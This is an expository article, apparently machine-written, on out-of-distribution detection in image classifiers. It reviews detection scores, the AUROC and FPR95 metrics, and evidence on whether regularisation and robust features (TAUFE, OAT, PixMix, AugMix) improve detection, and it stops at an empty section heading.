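# Regularisation, robust features and out-of-distribution detection

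## Out-of-distribution detection, regularisation and robust features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model is of a kind absent from the model's training data. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source and the same classes as the training data. In most experiments, an OOD input belongs to none of the trained classes, as with a photograph of a car given to a network trained only on animals. Some researchers try to improve detection through regularisation, meaning extra constraints on training. They hope that a constrained network will learn "robust" features and that unfamiliar inputs will then stand out.

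### Why a classifier needs a detection score

A neural classifier first turns an image into a long list of numbers, its features, at the second-to-last ("penultimate") layer. A final linear layer converts the features into one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The sum runs over only the trained classes, so their probabilities always add up to one, leaving no probability for "none of these". A trained class therefore gets the highest probability for any input. Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition*, describe the network as "forced to choose from a set of known labels". The design assumes that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the closed-world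 assumption in *OpenOOD*.

A classifier often gives one class a high probability even when the input fits none of them, because the exponential in the softmax magnifies small differences between logits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the top class received an average probability of 91%. That probability is worthless as a measure of confidence, but real digits usually received an even higher one, so ranking images by their top probability still placed a digit above a noise image about 90% of the time.

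A detection score is a number $S(x)$, computed from the trained network, that ranks inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. The system accepts an input if $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$ and otherwise abstains, for instance by passing the case to a person. Practitioners usually set $\lambda$ to the value that 95% of in-distribution inputs reach, which requires no out-of-distribution examples. Most scores in use are "post-hoc", which means that they work on a finished network without retraining it.

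### AUROC and FPR95

The standard measure of a score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two OOD inputs score 0.85 and 0.50. The ID inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than both OOD inputs, while those at 0.80 and 0.60 score higher than only the OOD input at 0.50. The ID input therefore scores higher in six of the eight ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scoring would give 50%.

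That count depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores are squared, the ID inputs score 0.90, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36, the OOD inputs score 0.72 and 0.25, and the same six pairs are still ranked correctly. Any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the AUROC unchanged. So if a new training method lowers a network's confidence on all inputs, ID and OOD alike, without reordering them, detection gets neither better nor worse. This rule applies when a single function is applied to the final scores, but an earlier change, for example to the logits, can reorder the inputs.

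FPR95, the other common measure, is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only four ID inputs, the closest option is to accept all four, at a threshold of 0.60. This also accepts one of the two OOD inputs, the one at 0.85, so FPR95 is 50%. Like the other measure, FPR95 depends only on the order of the inputs, but it reflects only the overlap between the lowest-scoring ID inputs and the highest-scoring OOD inputs, so the two measures can give rather different results for the same score.

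Papers differ on whether ID or OOD inputs count as the "positive" class, which affects the FPR95 they report but not the AUROC. Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are, so a detector with an AUROC of 95% could still raise mostly false alarms if only one input in a million is OOD.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An input can differ from the training data by showing a new class of object (semantic shift) or by showing a trained class that looks different, such as a blurred, snowy or ink-drawn version (covariate shift). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that in the standard setting only semantic shift makes an input OOD, since a blurry dog is still a dog. They also test a harder setting, "full-spectrum" detection, in which the ID test set includes covariate-shifted images. A good detector has to accept these images, so a score that flags anything odd-looking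 fails.

OpenOOD is the field's shared benchmark, a collection of datasets and reimplemented methods that lets researchers compare detectors under one protocol. The first version covered 35 methods and version 1.5 covers 40. Each test is named after its ID dataset: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes), ImageNet-1K (larger photographs in 1,000 classes) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one OOD set because they showed objects that CIFAR classes already cover. They also tune each method on outlier classes that do not appear in the test, which earlier papers often failed to do.

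The benchmark divides its OOD sets into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images show other everyday objects, and the far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and landscapes. Yang and colleagues originally defined the two groups by type of shift. Near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in semantics, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious change of style. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for this rule, so Zhang and colleagues sort its OOD sets by how difficult they are for existing detectors. This is part of the reason near-OOD detection is harder than far-OOD detection on ImageNet.

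### The families of score

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) sorts 21 current scores into five groups by the part of the network they take information from. Four broad families are enough to follow most of the debate on regularisation.

**Output-based scores** use the logits or probabilities. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the top-class probability that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead, which in its simplest form is

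$$-E(x) = \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

Adding 10 to every logit raises the energy score by 10 but leaves MSP unchanged, because MSP depends only on the gaps between logits. MSP therefore discards the overall size of the logits, even though ID inputs tend to produce larger ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number have nearly equal softmax scores, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Averaged over six OOD sets, switching from MSP to energy cut FPR95 from 51% to 33% on a CIFAR-10 network. AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on the textures set it fell by three points.

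**Feature-distance scores** ignore the output and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

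$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector. The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where training features vary little. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, but Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features fail a statistical test for this. Their alternative, which doesn't need the assumption, scales every feature vector to length one and takes the distance to the k-th nearest training example, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. On the same CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the average FPR95 to 29%, from 38% with Mahalanobis distance.

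**Feature-statistics scores** use several layers at once. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) compute a Gram matrix for each layer, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of feature channels activates together. For each class, they store the lowest and highest value of each entry across the training images. The score for a test image adds a penalty for each entry outside the range for its predicted class. The total is large if, for example, the network predicts "dog" but its intermediate activity is unlike that for any dog in the training set.

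**Activation-editing methods** change the penultimate features and then apply an ordinary score, usually energy. They are motivated by the observation that OOD inputs often produce abnormally large activations. *ReAct* (2021) clips every activation at a ceiling, such as the 90th percentile of ID activations. SCALE, the method of *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), instead divides the sum of an input's activations by the sum of its largest ones, then multiplies all the activations by the exponential of that ratio. Inputs with activity concentrated in a few units are scaled up less than those with more evenly spread activity. Because every feature of an input is multiplied by the same factor, the order of the logits, and therefore the predicted class, stays the same as long as the final layer's bias terms are negligible. *AdaSCALE* (2025),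 a successor, describes SCALE as the best method to date on ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

Zhang and colleagues ran most of these on standard networks without special training. Their AUROC figures, in per cent:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
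| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Gram matrices | 58.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 79.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |

No score is best on every benchmark. The nearest-neighbour score leads this group on CIFAR-10 but falls well behind plain MSP on near-OOD ImageNet, where Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance. The Mahalanobis result contrasts with the original paper, in which Lee and colleagues beat the best earlier method in every OOD test they ran. Zhang and colleagues list that paper among those that tuned their settings on test samples, which may partly explain the difference. The upstream effect mentioned above also appears in the same benchmark. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant before the softmax, raises MSP's near-OOD figure on ImageNet from 76.0% to 77.1%.

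### What a regulariser is

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss $L$, a measure of how wrong its outputs are on the training data. Rabin and colleagues define regularisation as a constraint on learning that takes the form of an added penalty:

$$\hat{L} = L + \lambda R$$

$R$ measures how far the network departs from some preferred behaviour, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the detection threshold) sets how heavily training penalises that departure. In weight decay, the classic example, $R$ is the sum of the squared weights, so training favours small weights.

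Label smoothing replaces the usual training label, which puts all the probability on the correct class, with a softened target. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Up to a constant factor, this is equivalent to keeping the usual label and adding a penalty to the loss on the divergence between a uniform distribution and the network's output.

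Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, counts as a regulariser for a similar reason. The loss on altered images equals the loss on the originals plus any extra loss the alteration causes, and this extra loss plays the role of $R$. For example, training on blurred images of dogs labelled "dog" penalises reliance on any feature that blur destroys. Researchers have worked out the penalty more explicitly for some augmentations. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, and CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another. Rabin and colleagues cite analyses in which the Mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus terms in the network's gradients, which measure how sharply the output changes with the input.

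### Three senses of "robust feature"

A robust feature stays informative about the class when the input changes in ways that don't affect the class. People use the term in at least three senses, depending on which changes they mean.

The strictest sense concerns adversarial perturbations, changes to the pixels that are too small for a person to notice and that someone has chosen to make the classifier fail. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supply the formal definition. Take two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ from images to numbers, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

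$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Taking the infimum means that an adversary picks the most damaging perturbation separately for each image. For a linear feature $f(x) = w \cdot x$ and perturbations of length at most $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation reduces the usefulness by exactly $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. A feature with usefulness 0.3 that loses 0.1 is robust. If it loses 0.5, its worst-case correlation is −0.2, and an adversary can make it favour the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such features useful but non-robust. Ordinary training uses both kinds because the ordinary loss rewards only usefulness. Adversarial training minimises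 the loss under the worst permitted perturbation, which discourages the use of non-robust features.

To show that non-robust features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as some other class, then relabelled it as that class. The new dataset looks mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on it did well on the original, correctly labelled test set, so the changes must have carried real information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights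 and do not directly use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed that adversarial vulnerability might have other causes. The definition of non-robust features still stands, but how much of the vulnerability they explain is disputed.

The second sense concerns natural corruption, such as blur, noise or bad weather, with no adversary involved. The usual test is average accuracy on damaged images. The standard collection, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity.

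In the third sense, a robust feature is one free of spurious cues, which are properties that correlate with the class in the training data without being part of it. For example, if every boat in the training set floats on water, a model can predict "boat" from the background alone. Colored MNIST deliberately creates this problem by tying the colour of a digit to its label. Krumpl and colleagues cite work in which models that learn such cues achieve high accuracy but fail once the data shift.

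A feature can be robust in the first two senses and still be the wrong one to rely on. The blue expanse of water is large and smooth, so it can survive both a tiny perturbation and a heavy blur. It also satisfies the formal definition, which averages over the training distribution, where water and boats occur together.

### From regulariser to detection

The argument for using regularisation to detect OOD inputs is that it gives the network robust features, which make unfamiliar inputs easier to tell apart from familiar ones.

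The first step fails if a regulariser changes the outputs but leaves the features as fragile as before, or if it provides a different kind of robustness from the one detection needs. The second step is less obvious than it looks, because the definitions of a robust feature above refer only to the trained classes and don't specify how the feature should respond to an object from outside them. "Has fur and four legs" separates dogs from trucks under noise, blur and attack, but it responds just as strongly to a bear. If a network keeps only features of that sort, it can map a bear and a dog to the same place in feature space (this is called feature collapse), and no score computed from those features can separate them. Rabin and colleagues worry that a regulariser that helps a network generalise might also lead it to confidently classify things it was never trained on.

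## The view that robust features improve detection

Some researchers think that a classifier gives confident answers on unfamiliar inputs because it has learned the wrong features. If so, training that discourages those features should also improve detection. In *On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection*, Mitros and Mac Namee (2021) interpret overconfidence on ambiguous inputs as a sign that networks overfit to spurious correlations, and propose regularised training as a remedy. Other researchers built a regulariser to improve accuracy or resistance to attack, then checked whether it also improved detection.

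### The argument from spurious cues

A network will use almost anything in the training images that correlates with the label. Park, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, call such a cue an "undesirable feature" if the task doesn't require it. For example, camels often appear in deserts, so sand in the background helps a network identify them, although sand isn't needed to recognise a camel.

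The next premise is that OOD images contain the same cues. A photograph of a jeep in the dunes contains sand, so a network that relies on sand to recognise camels may label it "camel" with high confidence. The last premise is that the network loses this confidence once it stops relying on such cues. If sand no longer counts as evidence for any class, the jeep photograph should produce small logits, and a detection score can separate it from photographs of camels.

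These premises need different evidence. To show that a network relies on a cue, an experimenter can measure accuracy on images where the cue and the class do not occur together, such as camels on roads. Showing that OOD images share the cue requires evidence that the same features respond outside the trained classes. Only a detection test before and after removing the reliance can show whether removing it helps detection. Most of the experiments below focus on accuracy, and for some, detection results appear only in a supplement.

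Even if all the premises hold, the argument covers only some OOD images. For example, removing spurious cues would not stop a network from classifying a bear as a dog, because fur and four legs are good evidence for a dog.

Park and colleagues give a formal definition that shows the same difficulty. Let $\tilde{x}$ be an OOD image, $y$ a label and $f$ a feature. The feature is undesirable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\max_y \big|\mathrm{Corr}(f(\tilde{x}),\, y)\big|\Big] \ge \rho$$

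where Corr is a measure of correlation and $\rho$ is a fixed threshold. In words, the feature points strongly to some class even on images that belong to none. A desirable feature is one that correlates with the true label on the training data and doesn't meet this condition. The definition therefore depends on which OOD images one chooses. If they include bears, "has fur and four legs" becomes an undesirable feature for a dog classifier, and removing it would presumably hurt accuracy on dogs.

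### Smoothing the input density

In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) define robustness through attribution, the change in a network's logits when part of the input is removed. A feature is robust if its attribution stays nearly constant across images and classes, and non-robust if its attribution changes greatly after slight changes to the input. A network that relies on robust features should therefore have logits that vary smoothly with the input, and they propose a regulariser that encourages this smoothness.

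The derivation treats the classifier as if it also described how likely each image is. Write $z_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$, and define the joint density of an image and a class as

$$p(x, k) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{C}$$

where the constant $C$ makes the density integrate to one over all possible images. Nobody can compute $C$ for real images, but it turns out not to matter. Dividing the joint density by the softmax probability $p_k$ removes the class and leaves the marginal density of the image alone:

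$$p(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \exp(z_k(x))$$

Taking the logarithm turns $C$ into a separate term that doesn't depend on $x$, so it disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \nabla_x \log \sum_k \exp(z_k(x)) = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k(x)$$

The regularised loss adds the length of this gradient to the ordinary loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{L} = L + \lambda\, \Big\lVert \nabla_x \log \sum_k \exp(z_k(x)) \Big\rVert$$

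The expression inside the gradient is the energy score from the previous section, so the penalty makes that score change slowly around each training image. Small changes to familiar inputs should therefore affect the score less, but the penalty doesn't require the score to be lower for unfamiliar inputs.

An older regulariser penalises only the gradient of the labelled class's logit. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues show that this penalty smooths the density of images given that class, but argue that it overlooks non-robust features that affect other classes. Their own penalty averages over all classes, weighted by the network's probability for each class, $p_k$. The difference shrinks as the network becomes confident. If the labelled class has a probability of 0.99, its gradient receives 99% of the weight, so the new penalty is close to the old one.

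The exponentials also caused numerical overflow in training. The paper avoids this by picking a class $i$ at random and rewriting the energy as $z_i - \log p_i$, which standard software can compute stably. A faster version, labelled "efficient" in the results, takes one gradient of this difference instead of two separate gradients.

Most of the paper's experiments test whether networks rely on irrelevant cues and whether the penalty reduces that reliance. One uses BlockMNIST, in which each image contains a handwritten digit and an uninformative block, placed at random above or below it. The experiment measured how much a small network relied on the block, where the ideal is zero. The penalty lowered this from 3.66 to 2.26, whereas the older gradient penalty lowered it only to 3.46. Test accuracy fell from 99.1% to 93.1%.

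Another experiment uses photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour. Blond women are common in the data and blond men are rare, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. The new penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 49.9% to 85.6% and lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points. The older penalty reached 82.7%, but the gap between the two may be noise, since the standard deviations are four to five points. In Waterbirds, researchers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds, which a network can also use as a shortcut. There, the new penalty alone barely changed worst-group accuracy, from 62.9% to 63.8%.

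The detection test appears in the supplement. It uses a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, which the text describes as trained on CIFAR-10, although the table's caption names other training sets. The OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house numbers. The AUROC figures, in per cent, are:

| Training | CIFAR-100, label's logit | CIFAR-100, all logits | SVHN, label's logit | SVHN, all logits |
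|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.8 | 51.1 | 16.3 | 53.1 |
| Score matching | 20.3 | 52.3 | 32.2 | 49.6 |
| Older gradient penalty | 34.5 | 53.8 | 41.9 | 57.0 |
| Density smoothing | 37.2 | 50.7 | 33.9 | 57.0 |
| Density smoothing, efficient | 37.8 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 59.0 |

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues conclude that their regulariser significantly improves detection, but their table only weakly supports this. Every figure for the label's logit is below chance, and those for all logits are close to chance, from 49.6% to 59.0%. For comparison, plain MSP reached 88.0% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

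An AUROC as low as 16.3% usually means that the ranking is reversed. Flipping it gives 83.7% for the standard network on SVHN, which is normal for a simple score. The same change gives 66.1% for density smoothing and 53.0% for the efficient version. If the paper did compute the score with the wrong sign, the regulariser made detection considerably worse. The figures alone can't establish whether the sign was wrong, but either way they don't show that a network that relies less on non-robust features is a good detector.

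### Deactivating undesirable features

Other regularisers use OOD images during training. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) introduced OAT, which labels each OOD image with equal probability for every trained class. A feature that responds to these images then stops counting as evidence for any one class. The method improved accuracy on both ordinary and adversarially perturbed images, even with OOD datasets that people would consider barely related to the task.

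The paper takes this to imply that diverse datasets share undesirable features, the premise that connects spurious cues to OOD inputs. But the evidence is indirect because it comes from accuracy on the trained classes. Park and colleagues note that the effect of OAT is closely related to label smoothing, so some of the improvement could come from general regularisation rather than from shared cues.

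Park and colleagues also think that OAT handles features badly. A uniform label forces all the logits for an OOD image to be equal, which places its features at the same distance from every class, on or near the decision boundary. Training images share some of these features, so their features move towards the boundary too. Training a CIFAR-10 network with OAT raised the average cosine similarity between the features of different classes from 0.116 to 0.286, making the classes harder to tell apart.

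Their alternative, TAUFE, works on the features directly. If $f(\tilde{x})$ is the feature vector of an OOD image, the training loss becomes

$$\hat{L} = L + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\, \lVert f(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2^2$$

The reasoning behind TAUFE assumes that a training image's features are the sum of a desirable part and an undesirable part, while an OOD image has only the undesirable part. If so, shrinking the features of OOD images to zero removes the undesirable part from all images and leaves the desirable part unchanged. With TAUFE, the similarity between classes fell slightly, to 0.095. Because the penalty doesn't use class labels, it also works for tasks such as drawing a box around an object.

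Accuracy improved in nearly all the tests. With scene photographs from LSUN as the OOD images, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 94.2% to 95.0% on the full training set, and from 38.6% to 42.5% with only 500 training examples. The gains were often larger with little data, which fits the argument because a network can more easily learn accidental cues from a small sample. LSUN also helped more than images of house numbers did. Park and colleagues say this is because LSUN is more like CIFAR and so shares more undesirable features with it.

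TAUFE should be an unusually favourable case for detection. If the penalty succeeds completely, an OOD image has a feature vector of zero, and each logit equals its bias term. If the biases are equal, a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 10%, the lowest possible value for MSP. If the biases are zero, the energy score is also low, at $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Such an image should be easy to detect with any score based on the outputs.

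Park and colleagues tested this in their supplement by training with LSUN as the OOD data and testing on SVHN:

| Training set and score | AUROC, standard | AUROC, TAUFE | FPR95, standard | FPR95, TAUFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 92.2 | 92.2 | 20.7 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 93.6 | 93.4 | 20.1 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 83.3 | 82.0 | 45.8 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 88.5 | 88.4 | 35.4 | 37.8 |

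AUROC stayed the same or fell slightly, and FPR95 got worse by about two to three points in all four comparisons. The area under the precision-recall curve rose in three of the four. Park and colleagues say that TAUFE does not significantly affect detection and that they didn't design it for detection.

This result counts against the premise that a network becomes less confident on unfamiliar images when it relies less on undesirable features. According to the authors, TAUFE raised accuracy by reducing that reliance, but it did not make unfamiliar images easier to detect. This may be because the network learned to suppress features typical of indoor and outdoor scenes, which the test images of house numbers may not contain. Detection might have improved on images of scenes or everyday objects. But if the method helps only with OOD images similar to those used in training, it requires some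 prior knowledge of which OOD images will appear.

### Two objectives trained on outliers

Mitros and Mac Namee also train with OOD images, but they aim at detection from the start. Their first objective adds a single term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda \cos(p_{\text{ID}},\, p_{\text{OOD}})$$

Here $p_{\text{ID}}$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}$ are the network's softmax outputs for a training image and an OOD image, and the stated aim is to widen the angle between them. A wide angle doesn't guarantee low confidence. If the network assigns probability 1 to "cat" for one image and probability 1 to "truck" for the other, the cosine between the two probability vectors is zero, the minimum possible.

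The second objective deals with confidence explicitly:

$$L = \max\big(0,\, \gamma + \cos(p_{\text{ID}}, p_{\text{OOD}})\big) + \lambda_1 \sum \Big| p_{\text{OOD}} - \frac{1}{k} \Big| + \lambda_2 \sum \lVert y\, p_{\text{ID}} - \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term again separates the two kinds of output, with $\gamma$ setting the margin. The middle term pulls the outputs for OOD images towards $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of classes (10% each for ten classes). The last term replaces cross-entropy and pulls the probability of the correct class, given by the label $y$, towards a chosen value $\alpha$.

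On artificial data of three clusters of points, with four displaced clusters as the OOD set, AUROC rose from 62% with ordinary training to 99.99% with either objective. Results on real images were much less consistent. The table shows AUROC in per cent for a large image network, with MSP figures from earlier publications as the baseline.

| Training set | OOD set | MSP | Cosine objective | Ranking objective |
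|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.15 | 92.23 | 94.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.60 | 99.18 | 95.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 88.54 | 92.44 | 94.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.41 | 72.94 | 68.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.44 | 99.68 | 99.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.38 | 70.50 | 62.17 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, both objectives beat the baseline on all three OOD sets. With CIFAR-100, they are almost perfect on SVHN but worse than the baseline on the other two. The paper marks one OOD set per training set with an asterisk, apparently because that set supplied the OOD images for training. For CIFAR-100, the marked set is SVHN. If so, the networks learned to recognise house numbers and got worse at recognising other unfamiliar images. Mitros and Mac Namee suggest that OOD images add no useful information when the training data already cover a broader range of features.

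Classification suffered as well. CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 77.4% to 72.8% with the cosine objective and to 64.3% with the ranking objective.

The same paper also measured how robust its networks were to natural corruption. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, the cosine objective cut the corruption error from 717 to 338 (the paper doesn't scale this measure to a percentage), and the ranking objective cut it to 259. Though much more robust, these networks were worse than the baseline at detecting two of the three OOD sets. Mitros and Mac Namee observe that stronger regularisation may harm detection.

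None of these experiments measures whether the networks use spurious cues. The gains on CIFAR-10 could come entirely from training the network on examples of what to reject, in which case the theory about robust features isn't needed to explain them.

### AugMix and PixMix

Researchers can use data augmentation to test whether robust features improve OOD detection, without an OOD label or a feature penalty. A label-preserving augmentation alters the image but keeps its original label, whereas Mixup and CutMix also blend the labels.

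AugMix is a widely used method of this kind. It applies several randomly chosen edits to copies of an image, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, then blends the results into one picture with the original label. The full method adds a loss that penalises different predictions for different versions of the same image. *PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) omits this loss from its comparison because it needs at least three times the memory per batch.

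Their own method, PixMix, also mixes in pictures from outside the training set. For a photograph of a bird, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the photograph, or with an edited copy of it, at even odds.
2. Choose at random how many rounds of mixing to do, from none up to a maximum of four.
3. In each round, pick either a newly edited copy of the bird or a picture from a separate "mixing set".
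4. Add or multiply the two images together, with randomly drawn weights.
5. Train the network to classify the result as a bird.

The mixing set contains 14,230 colour fractals downloaded from an art website and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular units in a network. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these images for their "structural complexity". A fractal has edges, curves and repeated shapes, as real objects do, whereas random noise is complicated to describe but has no organisation.

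The spurious-cue argument is a natural explanation for why this might help. Fractals appear equally often over birds, boats and dogs, so their textures and curves can't predict any class. A network trained on the mixtures should learn to disregard such patterns, and should then have low confidence on an OOD image made up mostly of texture. Hendrycks and colleagues found the improvement in detection surprising, and point out that training on altered images with ordinary labels could just as easily have made strange images look more familiar.

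Their ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50. The table shows the error on corrupted images, where lower is better, and the average AUROC over seven OOD sets.

| Training | Corruption error | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| Mixup | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| AugMix | 71.0 | 84.2 |
| Stylised images | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| EDSR noise | 65.4 | 71.7 |
| PixMix | 65.8 | 85.7 |

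PixMix has the best AUROC, six points above standard training. AugMix and training on stylised images, in which a neural network repaints each photograph in another style, both come within 1.5 points of PixMix without using fractals. All three methods also make the classifier more robust to corruption, as the view predicts.

Other rows break the pattern. Mixup reduces the corruption error by 5.5 points but also reduces AUROC by 7.5 points. EDSR, which distorts images by passing them through an image-processing network with noisy weights, is marginally more robust than PixMix but 14 points worse at detection. On CIFAR-10, AugMix reduces the corruption error from 26.4% to 12.4%, but AUROC falls from 91.9% to 89.2%. Networks can therefore become much more robust to corruption without becoming better at detection, which makes corruption tests poor evidence for the argument from spurious cues.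 These results don't refute that argument either, because tolerating blur and noise is a different property from ignoring the background.

### Robust features or exposure to strange pictures

A simpler explanation for the success of PixMix is that fractals and feature visualisations prepare the network for the artificial images in the test. Three of the seven OOD sets are computer-generated patterns, two of them different kinds of random noise and the third blobs. Hendrycks and colleagues report AUROC, in per cent, separately for each set in an experiment on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. They also include Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain on a large collection of real outlier images.

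| OOD set | Standard | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Rademacher noise (two-valued pixels) | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| SVHN | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Places69 (unseen scene types) | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Average | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |

The average for PixMix is 23 points higher than for standard training, and the three synthetic sets account for about 84% of that increase. On the four sets of real photographs, the average rises from 71.9% to 78.4%, which is still useful, but most of the improvement comes from textures and ImageNet objects. PixMix adds less than one point on Places69, which contains new types of scene and is the set closest to the training data. Outlier Exposure does little better than PixMix there, though it is well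 ahead on textures and objects.

These figures suggest that PixMix mainly helps to reject images that differ from photographs in their low-level structure. They don't prove that the fractals are responsible, and an ablation on CIFAR-100 suggests that the fractals account for only part of the improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the mixing set of fractals and feature visualisations, so that the procedure mixed each image only with edited copies of itself. AUROC was 86.5%, compared with 77.7% for standard training and 89.3% for full PixMix, so about three-quarters of the gain remained.

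The choice of outside pictures also matters. With fractals alone in the mixing set, AUROC was 88.9%, and with real photographs from the internet it was 86.2%. With a synthetic pattern of overlapping squares it was only 81.8%, lower than with no mixing set at all, so exposure to unfamiliar pictures doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

Some doubt remains because the ablations report only an average over the OOD sets, and that average again includes noise and blobs. Mixing an image with inverted and distorted copies of itself also produces some very unnatural pictures. Separate results for each OOD set, with and without the fractals, would show whether the self-mixing helps on real objects from new classes or only on noise.

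The first OpenOOD benchmark is a useful outside check because the OOD sets in its CIFAR tests contain real photographs, digits and clothing, with no random noise or blobs. Yang and colleagues report that simple preprocessing methods, a category that includes augmentation, can achieve the best scores in the benchmark, so artificial test images can't fully explain augmentation's success. They also found that extra outlier data seemed unnecessary or needed further exploration, which fits the mixed results of TAUFE and the two contrastive objectives. Post-hoc scores were generally no worse than methods that require special training, so a user who only wants better detection may be able to get it by changing the score used with a standard network.

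## The view that common regularisers harm detection

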